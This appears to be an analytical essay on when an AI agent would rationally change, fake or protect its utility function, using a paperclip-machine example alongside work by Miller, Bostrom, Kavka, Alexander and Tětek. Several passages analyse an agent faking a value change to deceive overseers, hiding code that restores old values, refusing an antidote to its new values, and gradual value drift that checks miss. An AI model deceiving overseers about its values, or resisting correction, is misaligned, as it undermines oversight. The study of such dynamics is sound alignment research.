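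Miller and colleagues argue that the best behaviour under u may include replacing u. This answers the objection that an agent could get the extra paperclips by adopting the behaviour that is best under the new function while keeping u. They imagine a villain with a scanner that reads utility functions, who will destroy everything the agent values unless it adopts a different one, so nothing the agent does while it keeps u will satisfy him.

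Apart from special cases, they expect an agent to change its utility function only if it cares how others will treat it and others can at least partly observe the function. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it would have no such reason to change its function.

In their simplest game, Alice can play Nice or Mean, and the agent promises her a reward for playing Nice. Suppose Nice brings the agent 100 clips and the reward uses up 30. Once Alice has played Nice, the agent does better by withholding the reward. Alice foresees this and plays Mean, so the agent gets nothing. Now suppose the agent visibly changes its utility function to subtract 50 points for breaking a promise. Withholding the reward then scores 50 and giving it scores 70, so Alice plays Nice. The agent ends up with 70 clips, which is better than nothing by its old utility function too.

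Threats can also give an agent reason to change its values. Omohundro, crediting Carl Shulman, describes an agent that starts to value retribution, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and reveals this to a potential attacker. Miller and colleagues add that an agent could deter blackmailers by making itself hate giving in. But they find it hard to define blackmail in a way that excludes ordinary trade, such as a barista withholding coffee until the customer pays.

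An agent can also lose by becoming trustworthy. In another of their games, an agent defends a castle that is as likely to be strong as weak. The attacker leaves the castle alone if he knows it is strong, destroys it if he knows it is weak, and raids the fields if he is unsure. An agent that can't lie will announce a strong castle, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If everyone knows that the agent can lie, its announcements carry no information and the attacker always raids. If the castle is worth 100 and a raid does 20 in damage, the agent's expected loss is 50 if it can't lie and 20 if it can.

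### Intelligence and lasting goals

Miller and colleagues argue against a strong form of the *orthogonality thesis*. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. On the weak reading, for nearly every such pair there is some environment in which the two are compatible. On the strong reading, they are compatible in every environment. But if a paperclip maximiser lives among agents that reward other goals, and is intelligent enough to see this, it won't remain a pure paperclip maximiser, so its goal depends partly on its intelligence.

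The argument leaves most of Bostrom's claim intact. He allows that some combinations of intelligence and goals may not last, such as high intelligence with an urgent desire to be stupid, and he lists winning trust among the reasons an agent may have to change its final goals. Miller and colleagues don't dispute that an intelligent system could have a goal as pointless as making paperclips. More intelligence may also not make a change more likely. The system in their story considers pretending to change but decides against it because its programmers would probably catch it. A more intelligent system might expect to get away with pretending.

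They predict the largest changes in *hyper-competitive* environments, where many agents compete for what they need to survive, falling slightly behind is fatal, everyone has the same technology, and nobody coordinates to limit the competition. An agent there gets more resources by giving more weight to whatever makes others treat it well, and competition pushes this weight towards 100%. An agent that gives paperclips only 1% of the weight still makes more of them than one that has perished, so the change serves its original goal. However, all the agents would keep more of their original goals if they could agree on a limit.

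Miller and colleagues think such an agreement is possible but hard to enforce, because an agent could secretly adjust its values to please one neighbour. They also think agents might or might not converge on a single utility function. For example, aggressive and passive agents can both survive if aggressive agents do well against passive ones but exhaust each other by fighting.

### Keeping u and signing a contract

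The machine may not need v to get the dealer's wire. If she only wants ten staples a day, it can keep u and sign a contract to make them, and it will produce the same 105 clips and 10 staples. Keeping u is also safer if the dealer closes, because the machine can go back to making 100 clips a day, while a machine with v would make 90. With a 1% daily chance of closure, the machine gains about 251 clips by signing the contract and loses about 246 by switching to v.

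*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly. The commitment is credible if others believe one will follow through. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives escrow payments and legal contracts as examples of ways to enforce commitments, and neither requires the agent to adopt new values.

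The machine might not need a contract. Suppose the dealer delivers wire each morning, counts the staples each evening and leaves for good if there are none. A machine with u could cheat her today and make 115 clips, a gain of 10, but would then lose 5 clips on every later day. With γ at 0.99, those later losses total 495 clips, so it makes the staples. Cheating would be worthwhile only if she took more than 40 days to notice.

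Miller and colleagues point out that reputation works less well for an agent that can rewrite itself. Such an agent could break a promise and then regain people's trust by changing its utility function, so it has less to lose and others have less reason to rely on it. If everyone knows the agent could make itself honest, its failure to do so may also look suspicious. Miller and colleagues compare this to a defendant who declines to cast a spell that would force him to tell the truth at his trial.

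Whether a contract can replace the change depends largely on what the dealer can check. The table gives the machine's daily output of clips, assuming the dealer sends wire only if she can verify she will get her staples.

| What the dealer can check | The machine keeps u and signs | The machine adopts v |
|---|---|---|
| The staples | 105 | 105 |
| The machine's utility function but not the staples | 100 | 105 |
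| Neither | 100 | 90 |

The change therefore has an advantage when others can read the agent's values but can't monitor or enforce what it does later. For example, the dealer may be about to retire and want somebody to keep making staples after her death. If no court or heir will count the staples, a contract gives her no assurance, but v does. Miller and colleagues suggest that agents could show one another their code, or let a trusted program examine it and report only their utility functions.

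A contract also fails if the other party cares about the agent's values themselves. Bostrom mentions that an agent may change its goals to satisfy other people's preferences about what its goals should be. A man who wants his wife to love him won't accept a contract that only requires her to act as if she does.

### Commitments that can be undone

Miller and colleagues describe a bargaining game in which two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree. If one of them would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably let it have $80. An agent could get the same result without changing its values by depositing $90 with a third party, who keeps the money if the agent accepts less than $80. But the agent's threat to refuse a smaller share is empty if it can persuade the third party to return the deposit, whereas a change of values doesn't depend on a third party.

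However, the change can also be undone or faked. The machine would do best by u if it convinced the dealer that it has v and then made 115 clips a day. If she has a chance q of discovering the fraud each day and leaves when she does, the extra wire is worth 15/(1 − γ(1 − q)) clips. The real change is worth 500 clips, so with γ at 0.99, the fraud is worth more if q is below about 2%. Even when a contract is impossible, then, a real change is better by u only if the dealer is good at detecting a false one.

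An agent could also adopt the new function but hide a virus that later restores the old one. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to look for such tricks, as will the changed agent itself, which will want to keep its new values. The resources used on these searches reduce the benefit of changing, and so does any suspicion that remains.

Even where no contract would help, an agent might be able to pretend to change its values instead of changing them. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies. It makes itself hate green paperclips and lets its enemies find out. They make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its old goal of having more paperclips. The enemies would never sign an agreement to make paperclips, but they might make green ones if they merely believed that the agent hated that colour of paperclip. Pretending would also avoid a drawback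 of real hatred, which would give the agent a reason to stop its enemies from making them.

Making a change hard to reverse also has dangers. In another example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance and start to value both products equally. A powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree, because by their new values the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, after accepting two changes that it judged to be improvements at the time.

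The agent could have prevented this by including a rule in its shared values against any later change that was worse by its original values. But its ally would then have to consider whether the rule also made it easier for the agent to drop the thumbtacks. Miller and colleagues think that provisions protecting an agent's old goal can make others trust the new one less.

### Kavka's toxin

In the examples so far, the other party usually wants the agent's new values because of how it will act on them. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a reward for an attitude alone. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in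 your account hours before you are due to drink it.

You would gladly accept a day of illness for $1 million. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, so drinking can only make you ill. If you know that you will then decide not to drink, you can't sincerely intend to drink now. Kavka concludes that intentions depend on reasons for acting, much as beliefs depend on evidence, so a reward for having an intention doesn't enable you to form it. *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide but not universal agreement that ordinary rational agents couldn't form the intention to drink just by deciding to.

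The machine is in a better position because it can install v. But Kavka's story also shows how a binding arrangement can replace a change of values. Your son suggests signing an agreement to give all your assets to your least favourite political party if you don't drink the toxin. You would then have a reason to drink it, so you could intend to. You would get the money, though the toxin would make you ill. Your daughter, a lawyer, then finds that the billionaire's contract forbids both such incentives and hypnosis.

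Kavka adds that a promise to yourself could help if you took pride in never releasing yourself from one. Someone with slightly different values could therefore earn the money. By your present values, becoming such a person might be worthwhile, but you would then feel bound by every foolish promise you later made to yourself. If the billionaire allowed it, the agreement about the political party would be better, because that agreement would stop mattering once you had drunk the toxin.

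A change of policy might avoid both. David Gauthier argued that the rational act tomorrow is the best one compatible with the commitment you make tonight, which means drinking the toxin. If he is right, you can form the intention while keeping your values. Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) criticises this view and a related one by Edward McClennen. According to *On the Rationalist* (2009), a defender of drinking has to show that your reason to drink outweighs all your reasons not to, not merely that you have some reason. That is hard to show once you have the money.

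Designers could make this decision for the machine by giving it a policy of keeping its agreements even when u favours breaking them. The dealer could then supply wire without counting staples, provided she could verify the policy and the machine couldn't rewrite it. But as Everitt and colleagues observed, every policy is the best one for some utility function. Where the agreement applied, the machine would act just as it would with v, but because it kept u, it could still make only clips elsewhere.

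### Ends that began as means

A person may also have reason to acquire a new goal when nobody else is watching. Suppose a man cares only about his health, and each run improves it by 1 point. When he runs for his health, he runs twice a week. If he came to love running for its own sake, he would run five times a week, but he would also run while injured, which would lose him 1 point a week on average. Judged by health alone, the new love is worth having, because he would gain 4 points a week instead of 2.

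An ideal agent would gain nothing from the change. If five runs a week were best for its health, it would already run five times a week. The man benefits because he doesn't reliably follow his best policy under his present values. The loss formula assumed that an agent always follows its best policy, so L can be negative here even though the world responds only to his actions.

He could instead promise a friend £50 for every run he misses without an injury. If this got him out five times a week, he would gain 5 points and avoid the temptation to run while hurt. The arrangement works because the friend can see whether he runs, but it fails if the friend lets him off. It would be less useful to a student who needs to read attentively, because a friend can check that she has the book open but not that she is paying attention. She may have no good alternative to coming to love the subject, though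 she could then keep reading when she has better things to do.

Bostrom's example is somebody who decides to have a child. She may predict that she will value the child for its own sake, although she doesn't especially value it now or even like children. She may want the experience of being a parent, which requires a change in what she values. She can't get that experience by promising to look after a child. Or she may already want to be the kind of person who cares about somebody else for that person's own sake.

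### Values about one's own values

If she has that wish, her utility function refers to her own values. Bostrom's example is an agent whose final goal is to become motivated by compassion. That goal is more ordinary than that of Omohundro's agent, which wants its stored utility function to have the value zero, but both agents have a reason to change their utility functions regardless of how anyone treats them.

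Let u* give the machine 1 point per clip and 20 points for each day on which it values staples for their own sake. If the machine keeps u*, it makes 100 clips a day and scores 100. If it replaces u* with v, it makes 90 clips and ten staples a day and scores 90 + 20 = 110 by u*, so the change is better by u*. A contract to make ten staples a day would produce the same goods but score only 90. No contract or verification can earn the other 20 points, because they are for valuing staples, not for making them.

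An agent can also have reason to change its utility function because storing it takes up space. Omohundro and Bostrom both mention an agent that deletes part of its utility function to save storage. Suppose the machine keeps a long list of scores for platinum clips. Keeping the list uses computing power that could otherwise produce 1 clip a day, and the machine expects the list to improve its output by only 0.2 clips a day on average. It should delete the list. If the owner can keep a copy and return it when the first platinum arrives, the machine can save the space without giving up its old values permanently, as long as it will still want the copy back.

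The change replaces u* with v, and the two can disagree. Suppose that, after the change, somebody offers the machine an antidote that would make it care only about clips again, along with 30 extra units of wire a day. It would then make 130 clips a day. That is better than its present 110 by u*, but worse than its present 140 by v, so the machine refuses. Some people would deny that u* was ever replaced, on the grounds that an agent that wants new values must already have had them in some sense. They would be right about a case that Miller and colleagues describe, in which an agent wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. That agent's utility function doesn't change when somebody proves the conjecture.

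## Repeated small changes and imperfect agents

The paperclip maximiser came to hate paperclips after two changes to its utility function. A longer series of changes can have the same result, even if each one is small enough to look harmless.

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander imagines Gandhi being offered $1 million to take a different pill, which reduces his reluctance to kill by only 1%. With 99% of his reluctance left, Gandhi would still be a pacifist, and the money might save lives, so he takes the pill and then gets the same offer again.

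Gandhi might decide to stop after five pills, because he needs at least 95% of his reluctance to murder to be sure of keeping his ideals. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of that reluctance left, and he doesn't mind going down to 90%. If he is always willing to give up another 5%, he ends up killing people in the streets of Delhi.

### A hundred cuts of one percent

The clip-and-staple machine can lose most of its clip output through repeated small changes. If it starts at 100 clips a day and each change cuts that output by 1%, it makes 99 clips a day after the first change. After 100 changes, it makes 100 × 0.99^100 clips a day, or about 37.

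Suppose a supplier offers the machine 100 such changes in one morning, and γ is 0.99. Each change makes the machine value something else it can make from wire. The first also makes it value each staple the supplier delivers as much as a clip. The supplier gives it 150 clips for accepting the first change, which reduces its output by 1 clip a day, a discounted total of 100. That is a net gain of 50 by u. For each later change, he gives it 150 staples. Under the utility function the machine has at the time of each offer, the second change loses 99 points and gains 150, and each later change loses less than the one before. A machine that judges each offer alone therefore accepts them all. By u, it has gained 150 clips and lost about 6,340.

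The gains and losses of the steps, all measured by u, add up to the gain or loss of the series. A series that is bad by u must therefore contain steps that are bad by u, and the machine accepts them because earlier steps have changed how it judges. The small size of the steps doesn't explain the machine's loss. If the supplier paid 150 clips every time, the machine would receive 15,000 clips for the same 6,340, and u would favour the whole series.

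The realistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues would predict the whole morning and judge it by u. It would refuse the first change, because accepting would lead to 150 clips and refusing to 6,340. That avoids the loss, but the agent also gives up the 50 clips it would have gained by accepting one change and stopping. Alexander finds it similarly odd that Gandhi should turn down a million dollars for a change that would leave him almost exactly as he is.

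Gandhi might not have to refuse if his later selves can also see ahead. Suppose there are 100 pills and each removes one percentage point of his original reluctance. At every stage, Gandhi will take another pill for the money unless he foresees that this would lead him to take more than five further pills. After 95 pills, he is willing to take the last five. After 94, he knows that taking one more would lead him to take all six that remain, so he stops. From anywhere between 89 and 93, he continues to 94 because he knows he will stop there. At 88, one more pill would lead him to 94, which is six further on, so he stops there too. The stopping points are six pills apart, and the lowest is at four. Gandhi therefore takes four pills, collects $4 million and stops without any oath.

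This protection is fragile. With 102 pills, the lowest stopping point is zero, so he refuses the first pill. He must also be sure how he would reason after more than 90 pills, when he would hardly mind murder.

### Fixed limits

Alexander's solution is to commit to a *Schelling point*, an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if Gandhi takes a sixth. After five pills he will want to move the limit to ten, but the friend will already have the possessions.

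The arrangement works only if Gandhi still cares enough about the penalty after five pills. An oath does little to stop him if the pills also weaken his respect for oaths. The penalty also has to outweigh everything he could gain by going past the limit, because the friend can destroy the possessions only once.

The machine could protect itself by leaving its owner a deposit of clips that it loses if it accepts a second change. That change would bring the machine a net 51 points by its new function, so a deposit of 60 clips would stop a machine that considers only the next offer. But the remaining 99 changes together would bring in 14,850 points and lose about 6,240, so a machine that looks further ahead would give up any deposit worth less than about 8,610 points.

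The agent also has to set the limit early enough. Alexander describes playing a computer game in the evening when he has work the next day. At midnight he wants ten more minutes, and at 12:10 he wants ten more, because he always gives extra weight to the next few minutes. If he decided earlier to stop at midnight, he can see playing on as giving up the only limit he is likely to respect. If he doesn't think about a limit until 12:01, he has no equally natural time to choose.

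The post *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* (2018) applies the idea to an AI system that improves itself in rounds. The system is sure it will remain safe with 95% of its present reluctance to hurt people, and it expects to make decisions faster with less reluctance. Its next version sets a new limit at 95% of what is left, which is 90.25% of the original. After 14 rounds, less than half would remain. The first version fails to foresee that reducing its reluctance will make its successor more willing to reduce it further.

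According to the post, such a mistake is hard to predict because the system has to anticipate the reasoning of a more capable version of itself, and hard to detect because the effects may appear many versions later. In one example, a system's concern for humans slowly turns into concern for the most intelligent species on Earth. Nobody notices until aliens more intelligent than humans invade and the system takes their side.

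A commenter replied that almost any AI system would want to avoid value drift, so designers needn't solve the problem in advance. Another doubted that all drift is bad, since an agent may adjust one value to make it consistent with the others. The post's author agreed that an aligned system would want to keep its values, but thought one with roughly human intelligence could still misjudge a small change.

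### Agents that fall slightly short

Tětek and colleagues examine how much harm such misjudgements can do. They take the model in which an agent chooses its own policy for the next step and drop the assumption that it always chooses perfectly. An *ε-optimizer* satisfies

expected utility of its choice ≥ expected utility of the best choice − ε.

Both sides cover the agent's whole discounted future. Suppose the machine's γ is 0.99, so its future is worth 10,000 clips, and ε is 100 clips, or 1% of that.

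If the machine never modifies itself and always chooses this well, its future on any day is worth at most 100 clips less than the best available. If it can modify itself, a small error today may include choosing a much worse successor. Suppose each program runs for one day and replaces itself with a new one the next morning. The programs make 100 clips a day through day 459 and nothing from day 460 onward. On day 1, the clips lost from day 460 onward are worth only about 99, so the first program is within its margin of error. By day 460, the loss is worth 10,000 clips, which is the machine's whole future.

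The upper bound follows from the same calculation. A loss of δ at step t counts as γ^(t−1) × δ at the first step. That can't be more than ε, so δ can't be more than ε/γ^(t−1). The agent also can't lose more than its whole future, which is worth at most 1/(1 − γ) if each step has a utility between 0 and 1. Therefore

expected loss from step t onward ≤ the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ).

For the machine, the bound gives these figures:

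| Day | Largest expected loss from then on, in clips | Share of the future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 101 | 273 | 2.7% |
| 231 | 1,009 | 10% |
| 301 | 2,039 | 20% |
| 401 | 5,571 | 56% |
| 460 and later | 10,000 | 100% |

The permitted loss grows by about 1% a day and doubles every 69 days. Tětek and colleagues use a series of policies like the one above to show that the bound is nearly exact, because some agents lose at least a fraction γ of the permitted loss, here 99%. If ε is zero, the bound is zero on every day, consistent with the theorem about perfect optimizers.

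However, the exponential growth doesn't require many modifications, because the exponent in the formula is the number of days that have passed, not the number of changes the agent has made. On day 1 the machine could install a single program that works for 459 days and then stops, and the loss would be the same.

The bound is also an average over what the agent might observe, so it can allow a rare disaster. To adapt an example from the paper, suppose a lamp has a 1% chance of lighting up on the first day, and the machine installs a successor that will never make another clip if it does. The machine's output from the second day onward is worth 9,900 clips. The expected loss is therefore 99 clips, which is within the margin, but the machine loses all 9,900 if the lamp lights up.

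In this model the agent replaces its policy and keeps its utility function, u. But it may end up with the policy that is best under v, and then anyone who wants clips is no better off than if v had replaced u.

### Impatience and false beliefs

If an agent cares only about its discounted total, its errors matter little, because they reduce that total by at most ε. Tětek and colleagues are concerned about agents whose designers care about the long run but use discounting because planning far ahead takes too much computation. A less patient agent can lose everything sooner. With an error of 1% of the future's value, the bound permits a total loss from day 45 if γ is 0.9, from day 460 if γ is 0.99, and from day 4,604 if γ is 0.999.

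A more optimistic result concerns what an agent stands to gain when it chooses. Under a theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, an ideal agent, with consistent probabilities and knowledge of every logical truth, never strictly prefers to modify itself. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned working note, argues that if the agent's estimates are slightly wrong, the errors add across the steps of the proof instead of multiplying, and on average shrink to zero as the agent learns. This is compatible with the exponential growth in the other model, which comes from measuring an early error again at a later date.

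Tětek and colleagues find no such growth when the agent chooses perfectly but has imperfect knowledge. They consider agents with a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs about the environment, or too low a discount factor. Such an agent makes the best choice by its own mistaken standard, so it doesn't install a successor that is worse by that standard. It may perform badly from the start, but self-modification doesn't increase its worst-case loss.

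That loss can still be large. Suppose that, when the agent predicts its next observation, its probability for any set of possible observations can be wrong by up to ε. Its loss is then at most

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.001, this bound is about 18% of the most an agent could get, and with ε at 0.01 it is over 99%. The true worst case is at least half the bound. Small errors matter this much because they accumulate as the agent predicts further ahead, but the bound is the same on the agent's thousandth day as on its first.

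Impatience can be just as damaging. Suppose the machine's γ is 0.9 but its owner's is 0.99, and the machine can either make 100 clips a day for a week and then none, or make none for a week and then 100 a day forever. The machine values these options at 522 and 478 clips, so it chooses the first. Its owner values them at 679 and 9,321 and would choose the second.

When an agent has several of these faults, the combined bound is the sum of the individual bounds. The exponential term is then present whenever the agent's choices are suboptimal by its own standard.

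### What a worst case leaves open

The bound gives the largest loss that errors of a certain size could cause, but not the probability of that loss. In the example, the machine's programs fail exactly when discounting makes the failure look small. An agent whose errors are scattered at random might never choose such a series of programs. Tětek and colleagues write that their results don't imply every imperfect agent will perform this poorly. They suspect that losses would grow similarly under a range of realistic models, but leave the probabilistic analysis to future work. They studied worst cases because they want guarantees for powerful systems.

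Their agent can also make any modification at any time, and nobody can correct it. Both assumptions make it easier for a large loss to occur. It is an open question whether an agent that knew the size of its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself. Knowing this wouldn't necessarily help in their model, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors.

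These results also do not show that values must drift over long periods. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a given set of values could, with high probability, keep shaping events for at least millions of years.

### Refusing, limiting or reversing changes

An agent that may misjudge changes could refuse them all. In the worst-case model, refusing gives the machine the best guarantee, because it stays within 100 clips of the best available future every day. Some AI systems may refuse changes even without a rule requiring it. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes the assumption that capable systems will naturally try to improve themselves.

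Refusing every change also means giving up useful ones. Suppose the machine can install a series of upgrades, each of which adds 2 clips to its daily output but has a 1% chance of permanently destroying its interest in clips, after which it would make none.

| Upgrades | Chance that the goal survives | Clips a day if it does | Expected clips a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 49 | 61% | 198 | 121 |
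| 100 | 37% | 300 | 110 |
| 200 | 13% | 500 | 67 |

The machine does best by stopping after 49 upgrades, when 2 more clips no longer outweigh a 1% chance of losing everything. If it estimates that risk correctly, it will stop there without a fixed limit. But if it estimates the risk at only 0.1% per upgrade, it will plan to install 949, and its goal will have about a 1 in 14,000 chance of surviving them. Even a fixed limit of 100 upgrades would leave it better off than refusing them all. The case for limiting the number of changes is therefore strongest when the agent can count them more reliably than it can judge their risks.

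If the agent can make each change safer than the last, it may not need to limit how many it makes. Suppose the first change has a 1% chance of destroying the goal, the second 0.1%, the third 0.01%, and so on. The total risk then never exceeds about 1.1%, however many changes the agent makes.

Limiting the number of successors doesn't help in the worst-case model, because a single bad successor can do all the damage. The agent would instead have to limit what its successors can be. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a similar condition for agents that edit how they learn. Such an agent keeps general guarantees of its ability to learn through repeated edits only if a single cap limits the complexity of every model the edits could lead to.

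Whoever enforces a limit on drift should also measure drift from the original agent. Suppose an inspector approves any version that keeps at least 95% of the previous version's reluctance to hurt people. The inspector will approve every step of the gradual decline described above. If the inspector compares each version with the first one instead, the second change will fail because it leaves only 90.25% of the original reluctance.

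Keeping changes reversible lets the agent accept more of them. Suppose the owner keeps a copy of u and, if the machine loses its interest in clips, has a 1% chance each day of noticing and restoring u. By the formula for reversible changes, with γ at 0.99, the machine then loses about half the value of its future instead of all of it, so it should stop after 148 upgrades instead of 49. But the owner has to check for the damage, because the machine won't report it.

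Restoring u may not restore the machine's old behaviour completely. *Layered Mutability* (2026) proposes a way to measure the remaining effect in language-model agents with a memory. Its authors edit an agent, add 50 items to its memory, and then undo the edit. They measure drift by how far the agent's answers differ from those it gave before, and calculate

remaining share = drift after undoing the edit / drift before undoing it.

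A share of 0 means undoing the edit restored the old answers, and a share of 1 means undoing it made no difference. If a similar share of 0.2 applied to a change that reduced the machine's output by 10 clips a day, the machine would still make 2 fewer clips a day after the owner restored u. With γ at 0.99, the discounted total of that remaining loss is 200 clips, which the machine should include when it evaluates the change, even though the owner can reverse it.
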